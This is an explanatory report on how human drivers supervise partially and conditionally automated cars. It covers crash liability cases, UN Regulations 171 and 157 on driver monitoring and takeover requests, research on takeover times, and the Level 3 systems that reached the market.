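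Insurers can also compare claim rates for cars with and without a feature. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars. They found no convincing evidence that it prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by crash avoidance systems. Some equipped Nissans crashed less, but they also crashed less on roads where drivers were unlikely to be using the automation, so something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible. IIHS concluded that partial automation was a convenience feature rather than a safety feature.

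The insurance studies could still have missed a real benefit or harm, because claims records do not show whether the system was on. If owners use the system for a tenth of their driving and it prevents a fifth of the crashes during that time, total crashes fall by only about 2 per cent, which is very hard to detect.

Nobody has yet shown that supervising an automated car is safer than driving a similar car with good crash avoidance systems, and the published crash rates are too poorly matched to show that it is more dangerous. In 2017, NTSB recommended that carmakers report both crashes and the miles people drove with the automation on. NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes but not miles, so its data can't be used to calculate a crash rate.

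### Who answers for a crash

The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors, juries and the parties to private settlements have instead divided responsibility for the crashes.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that the human operator of an automated system may take too much of the blame for an accident, despite having had little control over it. She compared the operator to the front of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator can protect the technology and the company behind it. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which public accounts focused more on operators' mistakes than on the systems that had confused them.

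The Tempe case fits this description in some ways. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, although the NTSB concluded that the company had supervised its operators poorly and had done too little about their complacency. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

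It is less clear that Vasquez lacked control. Her whole job was to watch the road, and she could have stopped the car in time if she had been doing it. Elish's argument applies more strongly to someone who tries to supervise and fails, like the drivers in Gothenburg who looked at the obstacle and expected the car to brake. It applies less well to the Ford driver in Philadelphia, whom prosecutors charged with homicide while driving under the influence. Newsday reported that the case was still pending in March 2026. Drinking before driving is reckless with or without BlueCruise, though the system also made it easy to drive 27 mph over the limit.

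A civil court can hold a driver responsible without excusing the company, by dividing the blame between them. Tesla settled with Huang's family in April 2024, just before a trial that would have tested whether a jury would do so. In 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided the blame that way in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The car went through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

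McGee admitted that he had not been watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla shared responsibility because it had let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and led them to trust it too much. Tesla replied that McGee had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash.

On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to the driver, McGee, and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Most of the $243 million that Tesla owed was therefore punishment for its own conduct.

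The verdict means that a driver's foot on the accelerator does not automatically clear the carmaker of liability, which could matter in Katy. But it does not bind other courts, and the jury heard evidence about one system and how Tesla promoted it in 2019. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict and refused to order a new trial.

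## Rules that keep the supervising driver attentive

Regulators in Europe and China are trying to prevent supervising drivers from failing to react by requiring the car to check on its driver. The most detailed of their rules is UN Regulation No. 171, which governments negotiated in Geneva at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It covers "driver control assistance systems", which are Level 2 systems on the SAE scale, and a manufacturer needs an authority's approval before selling a car under it. According to *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* (Mütze, 2024), the regulation is relevant to the European Union, Japan and Russia but does not apply in the United States or Canada. Frank Mütze works for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group that opposes parts of the rule.

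### What the sensors can detect

A driver monitoring system infers attention from physical measurements of the driver. The simplest kind uses a sensor in the steering system to measure torque, the twisting force on the wheel. A hand that rests on the wheel without turning it produces very little torque, so the car may warn a driver who is holding the wheel properly. A weight hung on one side of the wheel twists it much as a hand would, so the car may also fail to warn a driver who isn't holding it.

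Touch sensing avoids some of these errors. An electrode in the rim of the steering wheel detects the small electrical change when a hand comes close, so the driver doesn't have to apply any force. But it can't detect whether the driver is looking at a phone held in the other hand.

A camera can check where the driver is looking. It usually sits on the steering column or dashboard and uses infrared light so that it works at night. Software finds the face, estimates which way the head is pointing, and uses the position of the pupils to estimate whether the driver is looking at the road, a mirror or something else. Some sunglasses hide the eyes, so the system has to rely on the position of the head. A driver can also defeat the system by holding a phone up in front of the windscreen, as the driver in Philadelphia showed.

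Drowsiness monitors often work without a camera. They typically estimate tiredness from the steering, the car's movement within its lane, the use of the pedals or the length of the drive, as Infostart's *Új szabályok élesedtek, nálunk is kötelezők lesznek ezek az eszközök* (2026) explained. Most of these signs are much less useful in a Level 2 car, because the computer steers, accelerates and brakes.

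None of these sensors can detect what a driver is thinking, so they can miss one who is facing the road but thinking about work. *UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024) acknowledges in its introduction that monitoring systems cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". A gaze camera would also not have warned the Gothenburg drivers who hit an obstacle they were looking at.

### From the first warning to a controlled stop

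The regulation defines two kinds of disengagement. Drivers are *motorically* disengaged when they take their hands off the steering control, and *visually* disengaged when they turn their gaze or head away from every area currently relevant to driving. The manufacturer specifies those areas but may not include the dashboard or instrument panel.

Suppose a driver on a motorway at 110 km/h has both hands on the wheel but looks down at a phone and ignores everything the car does. The regulation sets a deadline for each of the car's responses.

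| Seconds after looking away | What the car must do by then | Distance travelled at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ask the driver to look at the road | 153 m |
| 8 | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 244 m |
| 13 | Tell the driver to take control immediately | 397 m |
| 18 | Begin to bring the car to a safe stop | 550 m |

A manufacturer can warn sooner or skip stages. The sequence is slower when the car is not approved for hands-free driving and the driver lets go of the wheel but keeps watching the road. The first request to hold the wheel can then come after 10 seconds, the stronger one after 20 and the stop after 30.

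If the car can change lanes by itself or with the driver's confirmation, it must also be able to do so during an emergency stop on a motorway. It should move towards a slower lane or the emergency lane where that is possible and safe. This makes it less likely to become an obstacle like the one in San Antonio.

The sequence works well for a driver who has fainted or fallen asleep, since a controlled stop is much better than driving on. It gives little protection against a hazard that appears during a short look away. In the earlier example, the headlights revealed an unlit car in a motorway lane at 120 metres. A driver who looked down at that moment would hit the car before the first request was due. Mütze objected that five seconds is two and a half times as long as a driver can safely look away. A two-second limit would catch more dangerous glances, but it would also produce many more warnings,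 and drivers might learn to ignore them.

Warnings can still help if they make drivers look away less often, and locking out drivers who keep ignoring them serves the same purpose. The original regulation required manufacturers to disable the system for the rest of the trip at least when inattention had made the car begin more than one emergency stop. UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024), which governments adopted with some changes, is stricter. It requires the system to be disabled for at least 30 minutes after a single emergency stop, after at most two orders to take control, or after at most three escalated requests within half an hour. The car must then ask the driver to read the information about how the system works.

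The amendments also address drivers who do just enough to silence a warning. The manufacturer must design the system so that nudging the wheel does not count as holding it. If a driver looks back at the road when requested and then looks away again for a second within the next two seconds, the car must repeat the request immediately.

In San Antonio, looking up for 0.2 seconds was enough to reset Ford's timer, and the UN rule allows the same minimum. The rule on repeated requests would not catch a driver who always looked up just before the first request. The regulation requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short looks away but lets them choose how, subject to the approval authority's assessment.

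### Hands-free driving and manoeuvres the car starts

Regulation 171 now has three versions. The original took effect in September 2024 and did not provide for hands-free driving. The 01 series of amendments became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025) and is the version in force in December 2026. Governments adopted the 02 series in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*). DonanımHaber's *Tesla FSD için Avrupa’da kritik aşamaya geçiliyor* gave January 2027 as the expected date for it to take effect.

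The versions differ partly in who decides on a manoeuvre such as a lane change. In a driver-initiated manoeuvre, the driver gives the command, perhaps with the indicator, and the car carries it out. In a driver-confirmed one, the car proposes the manoeuvre and waits for approval. In a system-initiated one, the car gives notice, at least three seconds ahead where possible, and proceeds unless the driver intervenes.

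| Version | Hands-free driving | System-initiated manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| Original, September 2024 | No | No |
| 01 series, September 2025 | On motorways, up to 130 km/h | On motorways, with hands on the wheel |
| 02 series, expected January 2027 | On motorways | On motorways hands-free, and on other roads with hands on the wheel |

Hands-free driving brings a shorter limit on looking away. Up to 60 km/h, the car must still ask the driver to look at the road within five seconds. Above that speed the limit falls in a straight line, reaching 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h:

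latest warning in seconds = 5 − 1.5 × (speed in km/h − 60) ÷ 70

At 110 km/h this limit is 3.9 seconds, during which the car travels 120 metres. The unlit car came into view at that distance, so even this limit would leave no room to brake. The car must also warn drivers whose gaze has not moved for a significant time, which may catch drivers who are staring blankly.

Governments have also discussed extending hands-free driving to "highway-like" roads, which have no marked pedestrian crossings, railway crossings or same-level junctions. At a meeting in May 2026, China's expert said the concept did not fit the country's road classification, and Norway's expert asked what safety benefit it would bring, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*.

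### Mercedes-Benz's German approval

On 20 November 2026 Mercedes-Benz announced that it had become the first carmaker with German approval for point-to-point assisted driving, CNA reported. The driver enters a destination and presses a button on the steering wheel. The system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, can then change lanes, leave the motorway, turn at junctions, and stop and start at traffic lights. Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, approved it under Regulation 171 after extensive testing, according to *Mercedes-Benz becomes first carmaker to get regulatory approval* (2026).

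Selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich are due to get the system in December 2026, and the rest of Germany in the first half of 2027. Regulation 171 has been in force since 2024. Some reports said it would take effect in January 2027, but that date fits its 02 series, which lets a car start manoeuvres on its own on city streets.

The car has ten cameras, five radars and twelve ultrasonic sensors, but it is still a Level 2 car. The driver has to watch for cyclists the sensors have missed and know which way the car is about to turn. The UN rule requires a request to look up only after the driver has looked away for five seconds, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres. Auto.cz's *Mercedes-Benz získal v Německu povolení pro asistenta, který zvládá celou trasu* described how drivers can correct the steering without necessarily switching the assistance off. That may encourage them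 to make small corrections early, like the drivers who shared the wheel in the Delft simulator.

A few days earlier, Mercedes had announced hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h on German motorways, according to mobiFlip's *Mercedes darf assistiert durch deutsche Städte fahren*.

Tesla's similar system took a different legal route, with the Dutch authority approving it in April 2026 under an exemption. Several other countries, but not Germany, accepted that provisional approval. In October Tesla renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after talks with the German transport ministry, which considered "Full Self-Driving" misleading. EU countries may vote on approving the system at a meeting on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

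### Other rules in Europe, China and the United States

The European Union also requires cars to warn distracted drivers who are not using any automation. *EU imposes sweeping car safety upgrades, eyes zero road deaths by 2050*, in The Brussels Times, reported that every newly registered car and van has needed a distraction warning since 7 July 2026. The Czech site volny.centrum.cz gives the time limits as 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more and six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. The warning must be visual and accompanied by a sound or vibration. The system must not identify the driver from biometric data and may keep only the information it needs to work.

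On a motorway, a driver who is steering may therefore get a warning sooner than the UN rule requires for one who is supervising with hands on the wheel. The comparison isn't exact, because the two rules define looking away differently. Drivers can switch the EU warning off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. If they ignore the warning, the system does not stop the car.

China issued a mandatory standard for Level 2 systems in July 2026, effective 1 January 2027. People's Daily Online's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) describes three categories: basic single-lane systems, basic multi-lane systems, and systems that follow a navigation route. More than 30 per cent of new passenger cars in China already have systems that follow a navigation route. The standard covers how the car interacts with its driver, what data it records,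 and how the manufacturer instructs and trains users. Training is a weak point of the UN rule, which requires manufacturers to provide clear information but cannot ensure that users read it.

The United States has no binding federal standard for how a Level 2 car must monitor its driver, so NHTSA relies on defect inquiries and recalls once the cars are on the road.

| Place | Cars covered | Main requirement |
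|---|---|---|
| Countries applying UN Regulation 171 | Level 2 cars approved under it | Monitor hands and gaze, escalate warnings, stop the car, lock out inattentive drivers |
| European Union | All new cars and vans | Warn a driver who looks away too long |
| China, from January 2027 | Level 2 cars | Meet minimum standards for functions, driver interaction, data recording and user training |
| United States | Level 2 cars | No monitoring standard, but carmakers must report certain crashes |

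ETSC sees an advantage in the American system. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), ETSC complained that Europe was "driving blind" because no central EU agency collects and investigates crashes involving these cars. Regulation 171 does require manufacturers to report serious crashes, but the reports go to the authorities that approve the vehicles.

### Ratings and the effect of reminders

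Carmakers also face pressure from consumer ratings, though they are not required to pass them. When IIHS first rated the safeguards on 14 Level 2 systems, in March 2024, it gave 11 of them its lowest grade, "poor". Two were "marginal", one, from Lexus, was "acceptable", and none was "good". IIHS wanted systems to monitor both gaze and hands, escalate warnings quickly, and slow the car if the driver did not respond. It also wanted the driver to start or confirm every lane change, so a car that met the newer UN rules could still lose marks. IIHS rated the design of the safeguards and did not measure their effect on crashes.

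Euro NCAP, a European organisation that tests new cars, began grading motorway assistance in 2020. It scored how well the car assisted with steering and speed control and how well it kept the driver engaged, then counted the lower score. Tesla's Model 3 got 87 out of 100 for assistance but 36 for engagement, so only the 36 counted. This is a sensible way to rate a supervised car, because better assistance can make an inattentive driver more likely to trust it.

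IIHS has also studied how people respond to reminders. In research released in 2024, 14 people who had never used Autopilot each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 attention warnings. About half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, apparently without moving it enough for the torque sensor to detect.

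The drivers quickly learned to respond to the warnings, which escalated beyond the first stage 64 per cent less often after the first week. But they had not necessarily learned to watch the road. Around the time of the warnings, they increasingly looked away and did other things, and afterwards they took their hands off the wheel again sooner. The study was small, and because every driver received reminders, it cannot show whether the same people would have behaved worse without them.

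The evidence on temporary lockouts is weaker. Teslas continued to crash after the 2023 recall, but there is no comparable group of cars without the update to show whether its lockouts helped.

### The dispute over hands-free assistance

Britain approved Ford's BlueCruise in April 2023, before there was any UN rule on hands-free assistance. The transport minister, Jesse Norman, said such systems made driving easier and could make roads safer by "reducing scope for driver error". Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, thought the approval had removed the clearest signal of who was driving. Until then, people held the wheel when the car was assisting them and could let go only when it was driving itself. The Times reported the approval as that of the "first driverless car", which supports the concern that people would be confused about who was driving.

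British and EU law allow a manufacturer to seek an exemption for technology that existing rules do not permit, if it describes how the vehicle will be at least as safe. Carsten also objected that this procedure required only paperwork and no independent track or road tests. The EU used the same procedure for a BMW system that treats a glance at the side mirror as permission to change lanes. A driver who checked the mirror out of habit might therefore approve a lane change without intending to.

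Since then, the UN rules have replaced some of these exemptions with common requirements, including physical tests. Manufacturers and the regulators who support hands-free driving rely on the camera to compensate for the driver's hands being off the wheel. This is partly reasonable, since a camera can detect a driver reading a message with one hand on the wheel, which a torque or touch sensor may miss. CLEPA, the European association of car parts suppliers, welcomed Regulation 171 as an improvement in safety.

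Carsten replied that hands-free driving depends entirely on the camera, which would have to detect every lapse in attention. That test is too strict, because no safety device is that reliable. A fairer test would be whether drivers miss more hazards with free hands and a camera than with their hands on the wheel. The Gothenburg experiment partly supports the manufacturers, because the hands-on rule made little difference to crashes, but it also counts against relying on gaze.

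ETSC objects more broadly that each new feature leaves the driver with less to do. Mütze cited research by Dunn and colleagues in which drivers experienced with Level 2 systems were almost twice as likely to drive distracted with the system on as when driving manually. He also cited a study by Reagan and colleagues in which people who had used the systems for longer were more likely to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. The Virginia Tech road study found no such link between automation and activities other than driving, so the size of the effect probably depends on the system, the drivers and how long they have had the car.

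Mütze thought it unfair to hold drivers responsible for manoeuvres they had not chosen, especially when nobody had trained them to supervise. He wanted governments to prohibit hands-free driving and system-initiated lane changes at Level 2 until scientists agreed that these features were safe, and to concentrate on Level 3 instead. But Level 3 systems work in far fewer places than Level 2 systems. Mercedes's Level 3 system, for example, cannot drive a car across Stuttgart.

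Some governments have also asked for evidence. In January 2026, China's representative asked the UN working party whether anyone had checked that earlier versions of Regulation 171 were safe enough before extending it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). Norway's representative asked a similar question. The head of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each version added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the previous one. This explained the timetable but did not provide the evidence requested. Norway welcomed the better driver monitoring in the 02 series but had reservations about the rest, because more hands-free driving and more manoeuvres started by the car could bring Level 2 too close to automated driving.

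## Conditional automation: the driver as fallback on request, 2017 to 2026

In a Level 3 car, the system watches the road, a job that supervising drivers do badly. The person in the driver's seat may read or watch a film but has to take over when the car signals. Before carmakers could sell such a car in Europe, governments had to change traffic laws that required the driver to be driving the whole time.

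### Laws that let the driver look away

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic sets common traffic rules for most of Europe and many other countries, but not for the United States. It requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. An amendment in force since March 2016 relaxed the control requirement. Systems that help to drive now meet it if they comply with UN vehicle rules or if the driver can override them or switch them off. The car still needed a driver, and the amendment did not settle whether that driver could stop watching the road.

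A further amendment, in effect since July 2022, allows an automated driving system to satisfy the requirement for a driver if it complies with the technical rules and traffic law of the country it is in. The permission applies only within that country, so each country still has to decide what the person in the driver's seat may do.

In 2012, Gasser and colleagues concluded that letting a driver look away conflicted with German law. Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in June 2017 to remove the conflict. The driver may now turn away from the traffic and the controls while the system drives, but must stay alert enough to resume control "without undue delay". Drivers must take over when the system requests it, or when they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the system can no longer work as intended. The Act does not specify a number of seconds, or how much a driver who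 is allowed to read should notice about events such as a sudden snowstorm.

In German law the person who switches the system on remains the driver. After a crash with the system on, as after any other, the owner's insurer normally compensates the victims first and may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), by the market research company S&P Global, states that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3, which is too simple for Germany. In China, Liu Fawang of the industry ministry's equipment centre said that the driver, the carmaker and the system's supplier could each bear part of the responsibility, according to China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026).

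Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further and gives the person a new legal status. Someone who sits at the controls while an authorised system drives is a "user-in-charge", not a driver. Prosecutors cannot charge a user-in-charge with speeding or dangerous driving if the system did it, and a company that the government has authorised answers for how the car drives. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts. (Vehicles with no user-in-charge come under separate rules.)

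When the car asks the user-in-charge to take over, their protection from prosecution ends after a set transition period, even if they have not touched the wheel. The car must also be able to cope safely with someone who doesn't respond.

| Law | What the person must do | When responsibility for the driving returns |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, 2016 amendment | Remain the driver | It never leaves the driver |
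| Vienna Convention, 2022 amendment | Follow national law | National law decides |
| Germany, 2017 | Stay ready to respond while looking away | On request or in obvious circumstances, without undue delay |
| Britain, 2024 | Stay fit to drive and able to take control | On taking control, or when the transition period ends |

Ministers planned to bring the whole British Act into force in the second half of 2027. Until then, an Act of 2018 provides for a list of self-driving vehicles and treats a vehicle as driving itself if nobody needs to control or monitor it. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that UN approval does not automatically put a car on the list. The agency first looks for evidence that the car can follow British traffic rules and that its maker has tested it enough in Britain.

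### From activation to a stop under UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 sets out what the car itself must do. It took effect on 22 January 2021 (United Nations) and was the first binding international rule for Level 3 (Future Transport News, *UN regulation increases automated driving speed limit to 130km/h*). At first it allowed up to 60 km/h in a single lane. The amended text (United Nations, *UN Regulation No. 157*, 2023) raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted lane changes. Governments have since adopted smaller revisions, such as limits on lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2025).

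The system is off whenever the car starts, and the driver must switch it on deliberately. It may engage only on a road that bans pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened. The weather must be suitable, the system must have passed its own checks, and a recorder must be working so that investigators can later tell who was in control.

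While the car drives, the person may look away from the road, for example to read, but must stay awake and able to respond. To check this, the car needs at least two signs of availability within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or an input to the controls. If it can't find two, it must warn the person at once, and if the warning goes unanswered for 15 seconds, it must ask the person to take over. It must also ask if the person unfastens the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

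The car has to deal with ordinary hazards without help. In the earlier example of the unlit car, a Level 3 system travelling at 110 km/h that detects the car from 120 metres away can stop by braking at 3.9 metres per second squared, ignoring the system's short delay. The regulation counts braking as an emergency manoeuvre only above 5 metres per second squared. It also requires the system to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle at any speed it drives, so its maximum speed depends on the range of its sensors. With a range of only 60 metres, it has to drive more slowly.

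The standard for other situations is often what a "competent and careful human driver" could manage. For a car that cuts in, the regulation gives a formula. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, measured as the other car enters the lane, is greater than

closing speed ÷ 12 + 0.35 seconds

with the closing speed in metres per second. If the Level 3 car is doing 110 km/h and the other 80, the closing speed is 8.3 metres a second and the limit is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of just under 9 metres. (The formula applies when the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.) Nobody could put down a book and help in that time.

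Removing the person from these decisions does not increase road capacity. The regulation requires a gap of at least 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, or 26.7 metres. With cars 5 metres long, a lane would carry about 1,890 cars an hour, fewer than the 2,160 in the earlier illustration of human drivers at motorway speed. Unlike PATH's radio-linked platoons, a system that relies on its own sensors needs room in case the car ahead brakes hard.

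The driver's main task is to respond to the takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. If the car can predict that it will reach its limit, for instance at a motorway exit, it must issue the request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. If the limit is unexpected, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

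The table shows the sequence for a car that holds its speed and then brakes to a stop at 4 metres per second squared, the highest deceleration normally intended for this manoeuvre under the regulation.

| Time after the request | What the car does | Distance covered at 60 km/h | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a signal, adds a sound or vibration, and turns off films and games on its built-in screens | 0 m | 0 m |
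| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the request stronger, with vibration | 67 m | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins to stop if the driver has not taken over | 167 m | 361 m |
| About 14 seconds at 60 km/h, 19 at 130 km/h | Comes to a standstill | 201 m | 524 m |

A car heading for an exit at 130 km/h must therefore request a takeover more than half a kilometre before the exit. Ten seconds is the usual minimum, but the stop may begin immediately after a severe failure of the car or the system.

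The regulation does not guarantee that the road will stay clear for ten seconds after the car requests a takeover. A car at 130 km/h that first detects blocked lanes at 200 metres would reach them in 5.5 seconds. The car must therefore keep driving after the request, and brake for the obstruction if the driver has not yet taken control.

To take over, the driver can hold the wheel and steer, brake or accelerate. During a takeover request, holding the wheel is enough if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, usually by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The system then switches off, and the car is not allowed to switch automatically to a Level 2 mode that continues to steer. A driver who was watching a film seconds earlier takes back the whole task of driving at once, although emergency braking and stability control stay on.

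If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car turns on its hazard lights and performs what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. It must stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. Only cars that can change lanes during this manoeuvre may drive themselves faster than 60 km/h. After the stop, the driver can't use the system again until the car has been restarted.

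### Whether ten seconds is enough

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the person's first deliberate input, such as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured it without any emergency. Twenty-six people sat in a simulator that drove itself at 70 mph and occasionally prompted them to take over. They could respond when they felt ready, and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds when they had only been watching and about 6.1 when they had been reading.

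Other experiments have produced much shorter times. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 publications, reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across the 520 results in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis. The averages in individual results ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

The overall average response time of 2.72 seconds is low partly because many tests put a hazard a few seconds ahead, and people hurry when they have to. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, drivers with 3 seconds before the hazard responded in 2.07 seconds on average, while those with 11 seconds took 3.47. The overall average is therefore a better guide to how fast people can act under pressure than to how long they need.

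Averages also don't show the slowest drivers, who matter most here. In a test that gave everyone 10 seconds to take over, the median time was 3.5 seconds, but the slowest person took 6.7. Takeover times typically have a long tail like this, with a few drivers taking much longer than the rest. If 50,000 cars each made one request a day, and one request in 100 went unanswered for ten seconds, 500 cars a day would start to stop on motorways.

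Research on what slows drivers' responses is less consistent. One study found that older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average and younger ones 3.61, but another found no real difference between the age groups. In the second study, heavier traffic lengthened response times, by almost a second for young drivers who had no other task.

Drivers take longer to work out what to do than to get physically ready to drive. Liang and colleagues cite experiments in which the time this physical preparation took hardly changed with the situation, perhaps because it is mostly a reflex. In an influential 2013 experiment, drivers given seven seconds still had a poor understanding of what was happening around them. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer steadily. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 1.3 kilometres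 in 35 seconds.

The UN's ten seconds is within the range of most recommendations, 5 to 15 seconds, although eight of the eleven studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate recommended the longest time they had tested, or longer. A study that tests only four and seven seconds can show that seven is better, but not that it is enough. More useful evidence comes from an experiment that tested six intervals from 3 to 60 seconds and found 10 seconds acceptable. A much earlier request might not help, because drivers who look up and see nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm.

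Ten seconds therefore seems long enough for most people to take the wheel, but many will do so before they fully understand the situation. That is less dangerous at a planned exit on a quiet road than beside roadworks in heavy traffic.

### Predicting whether a person is ready

A car could estimate how long its driver will need to take over and ask earlier if the driver needs longer, instead of giving everyone the same notice. Liang and colleagues propose adding a safety margin to the predicted takeover time. From the studies they compared, they calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average margin of 6 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds. Most of the notice would therefore be margin, and researchers know little about how large it should be for different people.

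The car would also need data for the prediction. Sensors in the wheel and pedals are well tested, but they mainly detect when the driver has already started to respond. A camera can track the driver's eyes before then, but poor light or an obstruction can stop it from working. Wearable heart monitors are at an earlier stage of development, and movement causes errors in their readings.

A simulator study suggests that information about the person will not be enough. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, had each participant face both a pedestrian and a crashed vehicle while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or performing a memory task. The researchers recorded heart rate, sweating and brain activity as well as driving. The type of hazard affected how people controlled the car more than the extra tasks did, and pedestrians led to longer and more variable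 manoeuvres than the crashed vehicle. A conversation is less absorbing than a film, so the experiment may understate how much distraction matters at Level 3.

If the scene matters that much, prediction will work best for planned handovers, when the car has already identified what the driver is about to face. It will be harder when the car requests a takeover because it has failed to interpret the road.

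### The cars that reached the market

Honda was the first carmaker to bring conditional automation to market. From March 2021 it leased 100 Legend saloons in Japan that could drive themselves in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h. It stopped making the model about a year later.

Mercedes-Benz became the first carmaker to meet the UN rule in December 2021 and began selling its system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. American owners bought the equipment and then paid $2,500 a year to use it, Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. BMW followed in 2024 with Personal Pilot L3, an option on its 7 Series in Germany.

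| Car | Where and when | Highest speed at Level 3 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Legend | Japan, from March 2021 | 50 km/h | Out of production |
| Mercedes-Benz S-Class and EQS | Germany, from May 2022 | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h | Updated models come without it |
| Mercedes-Benz S-Class and EQS | California and Nevada, from 2023 | 40 mph (64 km/h) | Updated S-Class comes without it |
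| BMW 7 Series | Germany, from 2024 | 60 km/h | Withdrawn in mid-2026 |
| Changan saloon | Chongqing, permit of December 2025 | 50 km/h | Pilot scheme |
| BAIC Arcfox Alpha S | Beijing, permit of December 2025 | 80 km/h | Pilot scheme |

The German companies gave mainly commercial reasons for withdrawing. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said demand was too low for the system to make a profit, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026). The system cost €5,110 and did not work in roadworks, in rain or below 3°C. A new Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel cost €1,450 on another BMW.

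A rough calculation shows why buyers hesitated. Someone who spent half an hour a week in suitable traffic jams, 50 weeks a year, would gain 75 hours of free time in three years. At €5,110, each hour would cost about €68. Level 2 gives the driver no free time, but it works at up to 130 km/h and on far more roads.

A Level 3 car also costs more to build because it has to keep driving safely after something breaks. Drive Pilot had duplicate steering, brakes and power supplies, according to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*. A Level 2 car can do without much of this because its driver is supposed to be ready to take over.

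Mercedes also had trouble with Luminar, which made the laser sensors for Drive Pilot, and ended its contract because Luminar had not met the terms. WardsAuto reported that Mercedes also blamed the difficulty of getting approval state by state in the US. The common UN rule has not solved this problem in Europe, because few countries have adapted their national laws to let people use Level 3. S&P Global named Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany as ones that have.

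Stellantis, whose brands include Peugeot and Jeep, shelved its own Level 3 programme in 2025.

China is moving towards Level 3 as the German carmakers pull back. On 15 December 2025 its industry ministry approved the two models in the table for certain roads in Beijing and Chongqing. Drivers may look away briefly but may not close their eyes for long, unfasten the belt or leave the seat, according to People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*. UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system* described the models as approved for sale. But Liang Fenghua, a manager at Changan's technology company, said in People's Daily's *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩*, published in February 2026, that ordinary consumers could only book a ride, not buy the cars. Liang's account is the better evidence on sales, since Changan makes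 one of the two models.

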